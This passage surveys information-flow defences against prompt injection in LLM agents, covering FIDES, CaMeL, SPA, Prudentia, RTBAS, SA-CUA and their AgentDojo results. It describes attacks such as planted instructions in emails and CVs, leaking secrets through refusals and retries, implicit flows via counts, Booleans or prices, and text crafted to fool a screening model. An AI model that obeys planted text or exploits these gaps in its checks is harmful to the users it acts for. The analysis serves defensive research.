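Garby and colleagues show that noninterference is possible for agents in general by proving it for every program in their calculus, including agents that write and run their own code. A computer has checked the proofs. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same inputs can produce different runs, so their theorem compares the probabilities of each outcome. Costa and colleagues instead assume a model that always gives the same reply to the same input. Garby and colleagues' theorem is also termination-insensitive.

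They also built an agent in the calculus and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed tasks at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of CaMeL, a leading defence, when CaMeL's policy checks were switched off. Switching them on halves CaMeL's rate.

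These results weaken the claim that noninterference is impractical, but the restrictions remain. The calculus lets a programmer keep conversations separate, so that untrusted text in one does not affect the others, and explicitly endorse data where a task needs it. Each endorsement is an exception that somebody has to justify. The theorem limits the damage an endorsement can do, because the guarantee for secrets still holds.

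### What a refusal reveals

In the formal loop, a policy violation ends the run. The planners that Costa and colleagues tested instead add a notice of the refusal to the conversation so that the model can try something else. This makes the agent more useful, but it also makes the refusal another input to the model.

A refusal can reveal information even when the tool returns no data. If an agent asks for a protected record, "permission denied" suggests that the record exists, which is the leak that Goguen and Meseguer's rule for hidden files prevents. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes attacks in which planted instructions make an agent attempt a protected action, draw a conclusion from the refusal and send that conclusion out in a later call that looks harmless. One refusal may reveal only one bit, but repeated attempts can reveal more. The agent can also disguise the conclusion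 by passing it through another tool first.

Chinaei argues that trackers such as FIDES miss this because the refused call returns no data for them to label. That is true of the permitted-flow policy if the software labels the refusal notice public. But the trusted-action policy should still stop the later call, because the attacker's instructions reached the model through untrusted text, which made the context label untrusted before the agent's first attempt. The channel is a problem mainly for systems that allow messages from untrusted contexts, as Microsoft's Teams policy does.

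Labelling the notice would also help. The decision to refuse depends on the request and on the data the check consulted, so the notice should carry the join of their labels. In the Teams example, the policy looks up who belongs to the channel. If the software sent the list of unauthorised members back to the model instead of showing it to the user, the notice would reveal part of the membership to the model and would need the membership list's label.

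### The Agentic Reference Monitor

Chinaei's own solution, the Agentic Reference Monitor, records refusals in the history it checks. It keeps a graph whose nodes are tool calls, the data they returned, individual fields of that data, and refused calls. Ordinary edges show which call produced a piece of data and which later call used it. When the monitor refuses a call, it adds a node for the refusal and a special edge from that node to the next call.

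Before each call, the monitor traces the graph backwards. It refuses the call if any data that led to it falls below a required level of trust, or if a path reaches the call through one of the special edges. Because the model's reasoning is hidden, the monitor treats a refusal as having influenced the next call.

Chinaei acknowledges that this assumption fails in two ways. An agent may respond to a refusal by doing something innocent, and the monitor will refuse that too. An attacker can also evade the monitor by waiting or inserting other steps, because the edge goes only to the next call. Under the published rules, when the monitor refuses the second call because of the first, that refusal should itself produce an edge to the third. Followed literally, the rules would make one refusal block the rest of the session. The prototype presumably avoids this, since otherwise a delay would not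 help the attacker.

The graph also covers less than a context label, because it links a call only to the data listed as its inputs. A call with no listed inputs receives the highest trust level. If the model reads an email and then requests the landlord payment using only saved values, the monitor would allow the payment unless the developer had listed the email as an input.

The evaluation consists of three scenarios that Chinaei constructed by hand, with no language model involved:

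| Scenario | Simple baseline | Agentic Reference Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a fact learned from a refusal | missed | blocked |
| Untrusted email text passes through a formatting tool and then into a message | missed | blocked |
| A contact record combines a trusted name with an untrusted address, and the agent writes to the address | missed | blocked |

The baseline accepts any argument that appeared earlier in the session's history. It is not a version of FIDES. In the formatting and contact scenarios, a context label would already be untrusted, and trusted action would refuse the message. The scenarios show that the graph can represent these cases and that checking it takes less than a millisecond per call. They do not show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, or whether it would stop an attacker who knew about the next-call rule.

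### Removing the feedback

Refusals can leak more information when a system retries, just as endless loops can when a program is restarted. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, where a language model writes a program and an interpreter checks labels while running it. The interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the labels do not cover. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it, so an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

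*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) closes the channel by never reporting a refusal to the planner. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows labels through the plan, including the labels of tests that decide which steps run. If the checker rejects the plan, the request fails, and the planner gets no feedback that would let it keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes.

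The agent also loses the chance to recover from a harmless mistake. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced the success rate of one type of injection attack to zero, but with no attack, they also reduced the share of completed tasks from 53 percent to 29 percent. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this drop to legitimate plans that passed untrusted tool results to sensitive actions.

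## Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

In the basic loop, the planner's model reads every tool result, but many tasks, such as forwarding an email, don't require that. If the software keeps a result's text out of the conversation, the text can't influence the next request, and the context label doesn't change.

### Passing results by name

Costa and colleagues use the term *variable passing planner* for an agent that works this way. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send their three latest emails to Ana, a colleague, as a chat message. The model requests two calls:

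```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to="Ana", message=#read_emails_0)
```

After the first call, the software stores the emails and their labels in its own memory under a new name, `#read_emails_0`. Only the name goes into the conversation. The model copies the name into the second request, and the software replaces the name with the emails just before the message goes out.

The parts of the second call now have different labels, whereas in the basic loop they were all untrusted:

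| Part of the call | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send a message | the user's request | trusted |
| Recipient | the user's request | trusted |
| Message | the emails | untrusted |

A policy can therefore require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. If one of the emails contains planted instructions, Ana will receive them, but they never reach the planner's model.

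FIDES hides only what would raise the context label. When a tool returns a result, the software goes through it as follows:

1. If an item's label is not at or below the context label, store the item with its label under a new name, and show the model the name.
2. Otherwise, if the item is a record or a list, repeat the procedure for each of its parts.
3. Otherwise, show the model the item itself.

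For an email, the model might receive the arrival time and two names that stand for the subject and the body, which is enough to pick the latest email. Once the context label is untrusted, further untrusted results go straight into the conversation, because hiding them would no longer keep the context trusted.

Expansion reverses this before each call. The software replaces every name in the arguments with the stored value, which keeps its own label. An argument that the model wrote itself keeps the label of the model's reply.

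### What the model can still see

A model can still see the structure of a result when its text is hidden. In a run that Costa and colleagues published, a user asks the assistant to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The software hides the channels' names and the senders, recipients and text of the messages, but the model can see how many entries each list has. It finds an empty list and adds Alice to that channel without learning its name.

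The context label stays trusted throughout, even though anyone who posts a message changes one of the counts and so may change which channel Alice joins. This is an implicit flow through the length of a list. The software could prevent this by labelling each list as untrusted and hiding the whole list from the planner, but then the planner could no longer count the messages.

Variable names can leak text too. FIDES builds them from the tool's name and the field's key, so the variable for a hotel's reviews contains the hotel's name. In the published example, the hotel's name came from the user. But if a tool used text from outsiders as keys, that text would reach the planner's model unhidden. Perl's hash keys have a similar gap.

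### A second model to read the text

Passing names around is not enough if the user wants a summary of the three emails, because some model has to read them. Costa and colleagues adopt a solution that Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the *Dual LLM pattern*. A *quarantined model*, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted text in a separate conversation:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarise these emails", input=#read_emails_0)
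send_message(to="Ana", message=#query_llm_0)
```

The software stores the summary under another name and labels it with the join of the context label and the emails' labels. The planner's model doesn't read the summary either, so the decision to send it stays trusted.

Planted instructions can still take over the quarantined model, but they can only change its answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. A policy could rule this out by requiring a trusted message as well, but that policy would then block every summary of untrusted email.

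The planner can also *inspect* a variable, which copies the contents into its own conversation and raises the context label accordingly. From then on the agent has the same restrictions as in the basic loop.

CaMeL separates the two roles more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the planner's model turns the user's request into a program and never sees the values the program produces. A quarantined model interprets tool results while the program runs. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and the software checks this record against a separate policy for each tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results that arrive during the run, whereas the FIDES planner can inspect a result and accept the higher label.

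Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes automatic hiding, a quarantined model and a tool for revealing hidden text. The developer chooses whether a policy violation blocks the call or sends it to a person for review.

### When the next step depends on the data

Hiding works best when the agent can settle the sequence of calls in advance. Costa and colleagues call such a task *data independent*. Write *D* for the set of possible states of the stored data, and *S*(*d*) for the set of call sequences, including the final response, that solve the task when the data are in state *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

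⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Otherwise it is *data dependent*. This definition fits their examples only if a variable's name counts as the argument, not its contents. If the contents counted, even forwarding an email would be data dependent, because different emails would produce different calls.

Their main example of a data-dependent task is a request to read the top three emails, check whether anyone wants a meeting, and create a calendar event if so. No fixed sequence works, since the agent must call `set_event` for some mailboxes and not for others. FIDES handles it this way:

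```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Is there a meeting request?", input=#read_emails_0, output=bool)
inspect(#query_llm_0)
query_llm(prompt="Extract the event details", input=#read_emails_0, output=event_details)
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

The first query uses *constrained decoding*, which restricts a model's output to a given format, here `true` or `false`. The planner inspects that word and, if it is `true`, queries for the event details and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

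Strictly speaking, the inspection makes the context untrusted because the word came from a stranger's email, so the trusted action policy would block the creation of the event. Costa and colleagues propose a looser policy for this case, arguing that a Boolean alone is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection.

However, besides the Boolean, the sender of the email also controls the date, the time and the list of participants, which come from the email through the second query. A policy that allows the call because of the Boolean must still specify whether a stranger may choose who receives the invitation.

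### Labels that carry the type of an answer

To express the looser policy, Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label. They order types by how much information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

An *enum* is a choice from a fixed list. A label has two parts, such as ((untrusted, public), bool), and the join works on each part separately. A policy can accept an untrusted Boolean in a consequential call but refuse an untrusted string. Types can also limit the release of secrets, since a Boolean about a confidential file reveals at most one bit.

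*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies a similar rule without lattices. The model that reads untrusted data may return integers, Booleans and choices from a predefined list, but no free text. The justification is that such values cannot contain an injected command.

That is a good reason to expect that the planner won't obey a stranger's instructions, but it doesn't show that the answers are harmless, because the planner still acts on them. If an agent asks ten questions about an attacker's email and each has four possible answers, the attacker can send the planner 20 bits, as the customer did with ten support tickets.

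The typed labels don't record this total. The join of bool with bool is bool, so the context has the same type after ten Boolean answers as after one. A policy that allows "one bit" of untrusted influence would therefore allow any number of bits. To enforce a limit, the software would have to add up the capacity of the answers, which a lattice join does not do. Type-directed privilege separation doesn't limit the total either, since it allows several values at once as long as each has a permitted type.

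Integers are also a problem because an account number can be an integer, so an attacker who wants to redirect a payment may not need any text. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) test such attacks, in which the attacker's value has the same type as the one the agent expects.

Counting the bits that untrusted text can pass to the planner does not help if one bit is enough to change the decision. In another run from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to look up a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers `true`, the planner inspects that word, and the assistant makes the booking. A hotel owner who can post fake reviews only has to control that one bit to get the booking. Seip and colleagues likewise argue that a single bit can make the planner take the branch an attacker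 wants.

The type of an answer limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, but the harm depends on the worst of those outcomes. It is probably acceptable to let a stranger's email decide whether a private reminder appears in the calendar, but it is not acceptable to let it decide whether to pay the landlord, even though both answers are Booleans. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose checking a source's role as well as the format of its answer. A document may supply facts for a report and a company directory may identify a recipient, but only a designated approver may authorise a release.

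### Testing FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose four simulated environments contain 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. They paired each user task with every attack goal in its environment and averaged the results over five runs. In the attack they chose, the attacker knows which tools the agent has and plants instructions to call them. The models were GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old.

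AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. For example, they marked all email bodies as untrusted because some attacks use them. This gives a clear baseline, but the researchers knew where the attacks would be when they assigned the labels, and someone labelling a real mailbox would not.

The policies also differed from the strict trusted action policy. Payments, bookings and password changes required a trusted decision, but the check ignored the labels of the arguments. The software allowed an email or chat message if every recipient could already read the contents and it contained no untrusted links. The software also allowed messages that failed this test if the decision was trusted.

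With GPT-4o, the numbers of successful injections were:

| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variable passing, no quarantined model or inspection | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without checks, FIDES did about as well as Tool Filter, which let 20 injections through. Tool Filter is a defence that asks the model at the start to discard tools the task doesn't need. Hiding untrusted text in variables was not enough to protect FIDES because its planner, unlike the simpler variable passing planner, could inspect those variables and then continue as before.

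The zeros depend on which attacks count as successes. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the runs. Across all the planners, they discounted attacks in which the agent requested a call that the software then blocked, and actions that the policy permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. They also excluded attacks that changed only the assistant's words, for example by making it recommend a particular place, although these may still mislead a traveller who follows the advice.

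The zeros also do not cover every attack on a payment. The payment check ignored argument labels, so if the user had asked for a payment, it would allow a transfer to an account number that the quarantined model had copied from a forged invoice.

The table below shows the share of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classed as data independent, which FIDES should be able to complete with a perfect model.

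| Suite | Basic, no checks (GPT-4o / o1) | Basic, with checks (GPT-4o / o1) | FIDES, with checks (GPT-4o / o1) | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% / 70.0% | 37.0% / 48.0% | 59.0% / 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% / 82.0% | 73.0% / 75.0% | 41.0% / 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% / 96.2% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 52.5% / 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% / 87.6% | 20.0% / 17.1% | 47.6% / 54.3% | 57.1% |

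With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. The exception was travel, where FIDES trailed by 32 points with GPT-4o and 7 with o1. Many travel tasks needed only tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context, so the checks hardly affected the basic planner. FIDES gained nothing there from hiding text, and it lost tasks because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

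Costa and colleagues say that FIDES approaches the ideal with a better model. That fits the results for banking and Slack, where o1 came within three points of the last column, but o1 was still 30 points short on office work and 22 on travel. When GPT-4o failed, the planner had sometimes mixed up variable names or made an unnecessary call that raised the context label. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

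One successful task depended heavily on how the data was labeled. The user asked the assistant to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the transactions' amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but not their descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This violated no policy, but whoever makes a payment chooses its amount and so could influence the decision. Amounts were labeled trusted only because none of the benchmark's attacks used them.

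The experiment also did not test the typed labels, because Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding, which most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need. The zeros are therefore not evidence that an untrusted Boolean is safe.

### Hidden results in later conversations

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it can't show what happens when stored results remain after a conversation ends. Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, a version with several requests in a row, with cases in mind such as when a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed. If the saved account number belongs to an attacker, the payment could go to the attacker even though the user's request is genuine.

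The SPA system stores the invoice with its label and shows later planners only what kind of thing it is. A planner can refer to the invoice without reading it, and the software fetches the value and its original label when the plan runs. With label checks on, agents reused a stored result in 89.9 percent of the cases that called for it, compared with 95.4 percent without the checks.

The planner could reuse the stored text without seeing it. With the checks in place, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, but task completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. In most of the lost tasks, a legitimate plan passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool, and hiding the data from the planner doesn't make it any more trustworthy.

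### Endorsement and declassification

To complete such tasks, a system must be able to make exceptions. *Endorsement* means deliberately raising the trust level of a piece of data, and *declassification* means deliberately releasing a secret. A policy that accepts an untrusted Boolean in a consequential call in effect endorses it.

Garby and colleagues provide an explicit `endorse` operation in their language. In their example, an assistant acknowledges incoming emails and puts a category in the subject line of each reply. A quarantined conversation reads the email and returns "general". This category has the email's untrusted label, and the function that sends email accepts only trusted subjects, so the program must endorse the category before sending the reply. The reply then goes out with the subject "general" and the fixed text "Acknowledged."

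This exception is reasonable if the category comes from a short list of known tags, since the worst a sender can do is get a reply with the wrong tag, but it would not be if the tag decided which department received a confidential file.

An attacker may try to trigger declassification, and robust declassification is meant to prevent this by requiring a trusted call. On AgentDojo, however, Costa and colleagues checked only the decision to make a call, not its arguments. The distinction matters because variable passing can put untrusted data in the arguments without influencing the decision.

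Suppose a user asks an agent to email an outside contractor a summary of recent project emails. One of those emails is from the contractor and contains planted instructions to include the salary figures from another. The quarantined model follows the instructions and includes the figures. The permitted flow check fails because the contractor isn't allowed to read the salaries, but the decision to send the summary came from the user and is trusted. The AgentDojo policy therefore allows the message, even though the contractor chose its contents. Microsoft's Teams policy would have the same gap in an agent that hides untrusted text in variables.

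### Approving the data or approving each call

The simplest exception is to ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES designed to ask less often. Its planner has access to its context label and each tool's policy, whereas FIDES reveals a policy to its planner only when the planner violates it. Before inspecting a variable, the Prudentia planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

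It can then inspect the text without asking, which makes the context untrusted, so every later consequential call needs approval. Or it can ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the context trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, and each takes one consequential call, the user has to approve ten calls with the first option and one email with the second.

The first option is better if no consequential call will follow. In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The task only required showing these to the user, so the planner inspected the text and finished without interrupting anyone.

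Endorsing an email takes less effort than approving each call, but it requires more care at that moment. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, the user has to notice it while reading the email. With separate approvals, the harmful call would appear on its own, although a user who has just approved ten others may not look closely at it. Prudentia has no similar blanket option for declassification. Its designers think the decision to release private information depends too much on the situation, so users approve those calls individually.

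They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based systems. Such systems got credit only for tasks they finished without help, while unprotected agents performed every action as if somebody had approved it. Prudentia's designers propose two measures to correct this. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the number of times the agent needs a person during task *i*, out of *n* tasks. The completion rate with at most *k* interruptions is

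TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *k*) / *n*

The other measure, *HITL load* (for "human in the loop"), is the sum of *v<sub>i</sub>* over the completed tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-5, the results were:

| Agent | Completed, unlimited interruptions | Completed, no interruptions | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
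| Basic, approval only if a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By these measures, labels give an agent more freedom to act alone. But the advantage of Prudentia over FIDES depends on the model. Prudentia's rate of completing tasks without interruptions was 6 to 9 points higher than that of FIDES with o3-mini and o4-mini, but 8 points lower with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, its HITL load was also higher, at 23.8 against 7.8 for FIDES.

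HITL load is hard to interpret by itself because it leaves out failed tasks, so an agent that gives up on difficult tasks will have a low load. The measures also assume an ideal user, who approves every necessary call in a successful run and stops every call that comes from an attack. They count how often the agent asks but don't measure whether people answer correctly.

The designers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Depending on the model and the site, planted instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no human help. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires it to read what strangers wrote. The result confirms that hiding works for data-independent tasks but provides little evidence about other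 tasks.

The extra planning makes Prudentia more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, an average AgentDojo task cost 4 to 10 times as much as with the basic planner and label checks, though still less than seven US cents. Prudentia's designers had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

*APPA* (2026) addresses the same blocked tasks by giving the agent a way to recover. According to Zhou and Zhang, it checks each proposed call before it runs and can continue the work in an isolated branch, under rules that define which exceptions the policy allows. In tests on a public set of agent threats and on simulated company workflows, agents with APPA completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results apply to the policies tested, and the tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so they can't be used to rank APPA against Prudentia.

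### Endorsing a value without asking anyone

Seip and colleagues try to remove the user from endorsement. Their system, SA-CUA, is for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a trusted button and a stranger's comment may appear side by side. SA-CUA first masks the whole screen, then uses rules about the page's structure to uncover only the parts it can trust. It blocks clicks and typing in untrusted regions. A quarantined model can read the full screen, but the planner receives that model's answers only as hidden variables.

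If the planner needs such a value for a consequential action, the value has to pass a check. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the quarantined model finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Another component, which has not seen the post or the name, works out from trusted sources which package to expect. Ordinary software then compares the two and endorses the name only if they match.

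Seip and colleagues call this *robust endorsement*, because the value cannot influence its own test. Asking a second model whether `termcolor` is the right package would not be robust, since an attacker could choose a "name" written to persuade the model. When the check compares the value with an expected one, the attacker can make the check fail but cannot get an arbitrary value through. The protection is weaker when several values are acceptable, because the attacker can still choose among them. The method also fails for a value that no trusted source can predict, such as the price on a new supplier's invoice.

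On one of the paper's benchmarks, adapted from an earlier one that mixes web pages with desktop programs, SA-CUA completed 86.2 percent of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B. CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use whose planner does not receive the screen's contents, completed 18.5 percent. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA.

One of its shortcuts fits badly with the argument that a single bit can be enough. The software reveals hidden untrusted text to the planner if the text matches one of 24 patterns, such as a price, a date or a rating, because text that short cannot express an instruction. It makes an exception where neighbouring items could together form free text. The planner therefore reads numbers written by strangers while its context still counts as trusted. If the user asks it to order the cheapest item, a seller can win the order by changing a price.

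## Estimating which inputs influenced a call

Hiding text from the planner works only when the planner doesn't need it. If an assistant reads a newsletter and then tries to pay the plumber, the basic loop refuses the payment because the context label includes the newsletter's label, even if the newsletter didn't influence the payment. Several groups have tried to avoid these refusals by estimating which inputs influenced a call and joining only those inputs' labels.

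The guarantee depends on whether the software uses the estimate before or after the model reads the inputs. If the software first removes the inputs estimated to be irrelevant, the labels of the remaining inputs cover everything the model read, even if the selection was poor. The software can instead let the model read everything and afterwards drop the labels of inputs that seem not to have mattered, but then a wrong estimate produces a wrong label, and an untrusted call may pass as trusted.

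### Answering again from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) use the safer method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Suppose an assistant answers a question from two trusted company manuals and an untrusted web page. The software has the model answer again from the manuals alone. If the new answer is close enough to the old one, the software uses the new answer and labels it trusted.

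It must not keep the old answer, however similar the two look, because they might differ in a single digit of an account number, and that digit could have come from the web page.

The method can take many queries, because a thorough search would try every subset of the documents, and ten documents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. In a faster version, the number of queries depends on the number of labels instead. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *RTBAS* that this version still needs 16 to 64 extra queries for a lattice with four to six levels. They also object that the method labels only the model's answer and does not specify how labels carry through tool calls. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could accommodate the method, but they leave it out for simplicity.

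### Masking text before the model acts

RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, selects the inputs in a single pass. Before each step of the agent, the software does the following:

1. A *screener* reads the whole conversation, divided into labelled regions such as the body of an email, and marks the regions that are relevant to the next step.
2. The software joins the labels of the marked regions.
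3. It replaces every region whose label is not at or below this join with a placeholder.
4. The model reads the rest and requests tool calls.
5. The software checks each call using the join from step 2, and asks the user if the check fails.

In the newsletter example, the screener should mark only the user's request. The join is then trusted, the software hides the newsletter, and the payment goes ahead.

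Step 3 uses labels, not relevance, to determine which inputs stay visible. If the screener marks one untrusted email as relevant, the join is untrusted, so every other untrusted email stays visible too. Instructions planted in an irrelevant email can then still reach the model, although the check in step 5 will treat whatever the model requests as untrusted.

In the published pseudocode, the software prepares a masked conversation for the assistant's final reply to the user but then passes the unmasked one to the model, presumably by mistake. An implementation that copied the pseudocode would give the reply a label that does not cover everything the model had read.

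Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model, the *judge*, which receives the conversation with a numbered marker around each region and lists the relevant regions. The other uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when producing the next. The agent first drafts a request with everything visible. A small open model then scores each input token by roughly how much harder the draft would be to predict without it. After the software masks the conversation, the agent writes the real request.

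To test whether such scores reflect real dependencies, they collected 3,424 pairs of an input and a tool call from AgentDojo runs, and labelled each pair by whether the call depended on the input. They scaled the scores so that the most influential token in a conversation gets 1. Where the call did not depend on the input, 74 to 86 percent of the attention mass lay below 0.2. Where it did, 14 percent lay below 0.2 for calls by GPT-4o and 44 percent for calls by Claude. A cut-off at 0.2 would therefore miss many real dependencies, especially in Claude's calls, possibly because the scores came from OPT-125m, a far smaller model that only read the transcripts.

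RTBAS feeds several statistics about each region's scores to a small neural network instead of using a simple cut-off. The network was right 81 percent of the time on test data. Its training data came from 40 cases in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues also used for the main evaluation.

An estimator that is wrong about one time in five would provide poor protection on its own, but RTBAS can tolerate those errors because it masks the inputs the screener leaves out. If the screener misses an untrusted email and the join comes out as trusted, the model never sees that email.

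### RTBAS on AgentDojo

The main evaluation used GPT-4o and 629 pairs of a user task and an attack. Zhong and colleagues labelled all text from outside sources as untrusted without looking at particular test cases, whereas Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Zhong and colleagues did not simulate a user, so the software skipped any call that failed its check.

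| | No defence | Judge | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of completed tasks, no attack | – | 10% | 7.4% |
| Loss of completed tasks, under attack | – | under 1% | 3% |
| Average cost of a banking task | 1.5 cents | 3.2 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Average time for a banking task | 4.4 s | 9.7 s | 8.7 s |

RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one case, text labelled as the user's own contained what may have been planted instructions, and the software did not track it.

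RTBAS's results varied widely by kind of task. On travel and office work, it completed more tasks than any other method tested, including the undefended agent. On Slack, it completed only 22 percent with the judge and 33 percent with attention, because many of those tasks require the agent to read a website and act on what it finds. Better estimates would not help with these tasks. If a user asks an assistant to look up a recipe and buy the unusual ingredients, the purchase does depend on the web page, so the correct label is untrusted.

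Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks to test confidentiality, covering shopping, payments and flights. An ideal system would prompt the user before any call that discloses private data and at no other time.

| Method | Asked unnecessarily | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS, judge | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS, attention | 16.2% | 10.8% |

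They then checked whether each call's label listed exactly the same categories of private data, such as card number or address, as their own annotations. The judge's labels matched 70 percent of the time and the attention screener's 57.3 percent. Labeling every call as using all the private data matched 56.7 percent of the time, so attention added almost nothing by this measure.

### When untrusted text makes the selection

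Zhong and colleagues say that the screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, which is true of a call's content. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, a trusted call comes from a model that has read only trusted text, so no hidden email can change the amount or the recipient. But the screener reads the hidden emails, and its selection determines whether the call counts as trusted.

Suppose a property manager tells an assistant to pay the plumber unless a tenant has complained. One tenant has written that nobody came. The plumber has also sent an email, with a sentence meant for the judge claiming that payments never depend on the mailbox. If the judge accepts this and marks no email as relevant, the software hides all the emails, including the complaint. The model may then pay, and the software treats the payment as trusted. If the judge had marked the tenant's email, the software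 would have asked the manager first.

This is an implicit flow because the plumber's text never reaches the planner's model but determines which other text does. Permissive propagation has a similar gap because the untrusted page affects whether the two answers agree, and therefore whether a trusted answer exists. No-sensitive-upgrade leaves the same gap when it stops a program before the program produces output.

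A screener could avoid the problem by reading only the user's request and each region's name and label. It would then have to guess what the emails contain, and often have to mark them as relevant to be safe.

### Looking for traces in the output

The remaining methods let the model read everything. The most direct one compares what went into a model with what came out. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, study ordinary programs that insert values into a prompt and use the model's reply as text, data or code. They sort the ways in which a value can show up in the reply into 24 categories, at five levels:

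| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | "GDP of France" reappears in the answer |
| The meaning | "fix the login bug" becomes "resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | a long document becomes two sentences |
| A signal | a product review becomes the score 4 |
| Nothing visible | the reply shows no trace of the value |

They applied the categories to 9,083 pairs of a value and a reply, taken from 4,154 Python files. They then built a checker that uses the categories to discard values that do not get through, and has a language model verify the rest. On 353 pairs that experts had labelled, the checker's *F1 score* was 0.923 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real flows the checker finds.

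The fourth level resembles an implicit flow, because a review reduced to one number can still determine what the program does next. The fifth is harder to interpret. One of its examples, the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", leaves no visible trace in the reply, but developers write such instructions to influence replies. An input can determine whether an agent pays even if none of the input's words appear in the request, so a missing trace does not justify dropping its label.

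### Influence measured in bits

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) look inside the model instead, using a method they call Geometric Information Flow (GIF). In their example, a company's assistant should recommend only applicants with at least five years' experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript adds an instruction to his CV telling the assistant to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and it does. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the company's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

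A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. To measure the influence of a passage *T*, imagine adding a small amount of random noise *U*, with variance τ, to its embeddings and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The flow from *T* is the *mutual information* I(*U*; *Y*) between the noise and the next token *Y*, which measures how much *Y* reveals about the noise. If the noise doesn't affect *Y*, the flow is zero.

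Computing this exactly would mean averaging over every possible noise value, so GIF uses a linear approximation. The matrix *J* describes how the model's internal state shifts when the embeddings shift slightly, and *W* turns that state into a score for each possible next token. If *p* is the list of the tokens' probabilities, the matrix *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*<sup>T</sup> describes how sensitive the probabilities are to the scores. Together these give

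*M* = *J*<sup>T</sup>*W*<sup>T</sup>*FWJ*, and GIF = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*)

where *I* is the identity matrix. Štorek and colleagues proved that I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + o(τ), meaning that any shortfall becomes negligible compared with τ as the noise shrinks. A computer has checked the proof.

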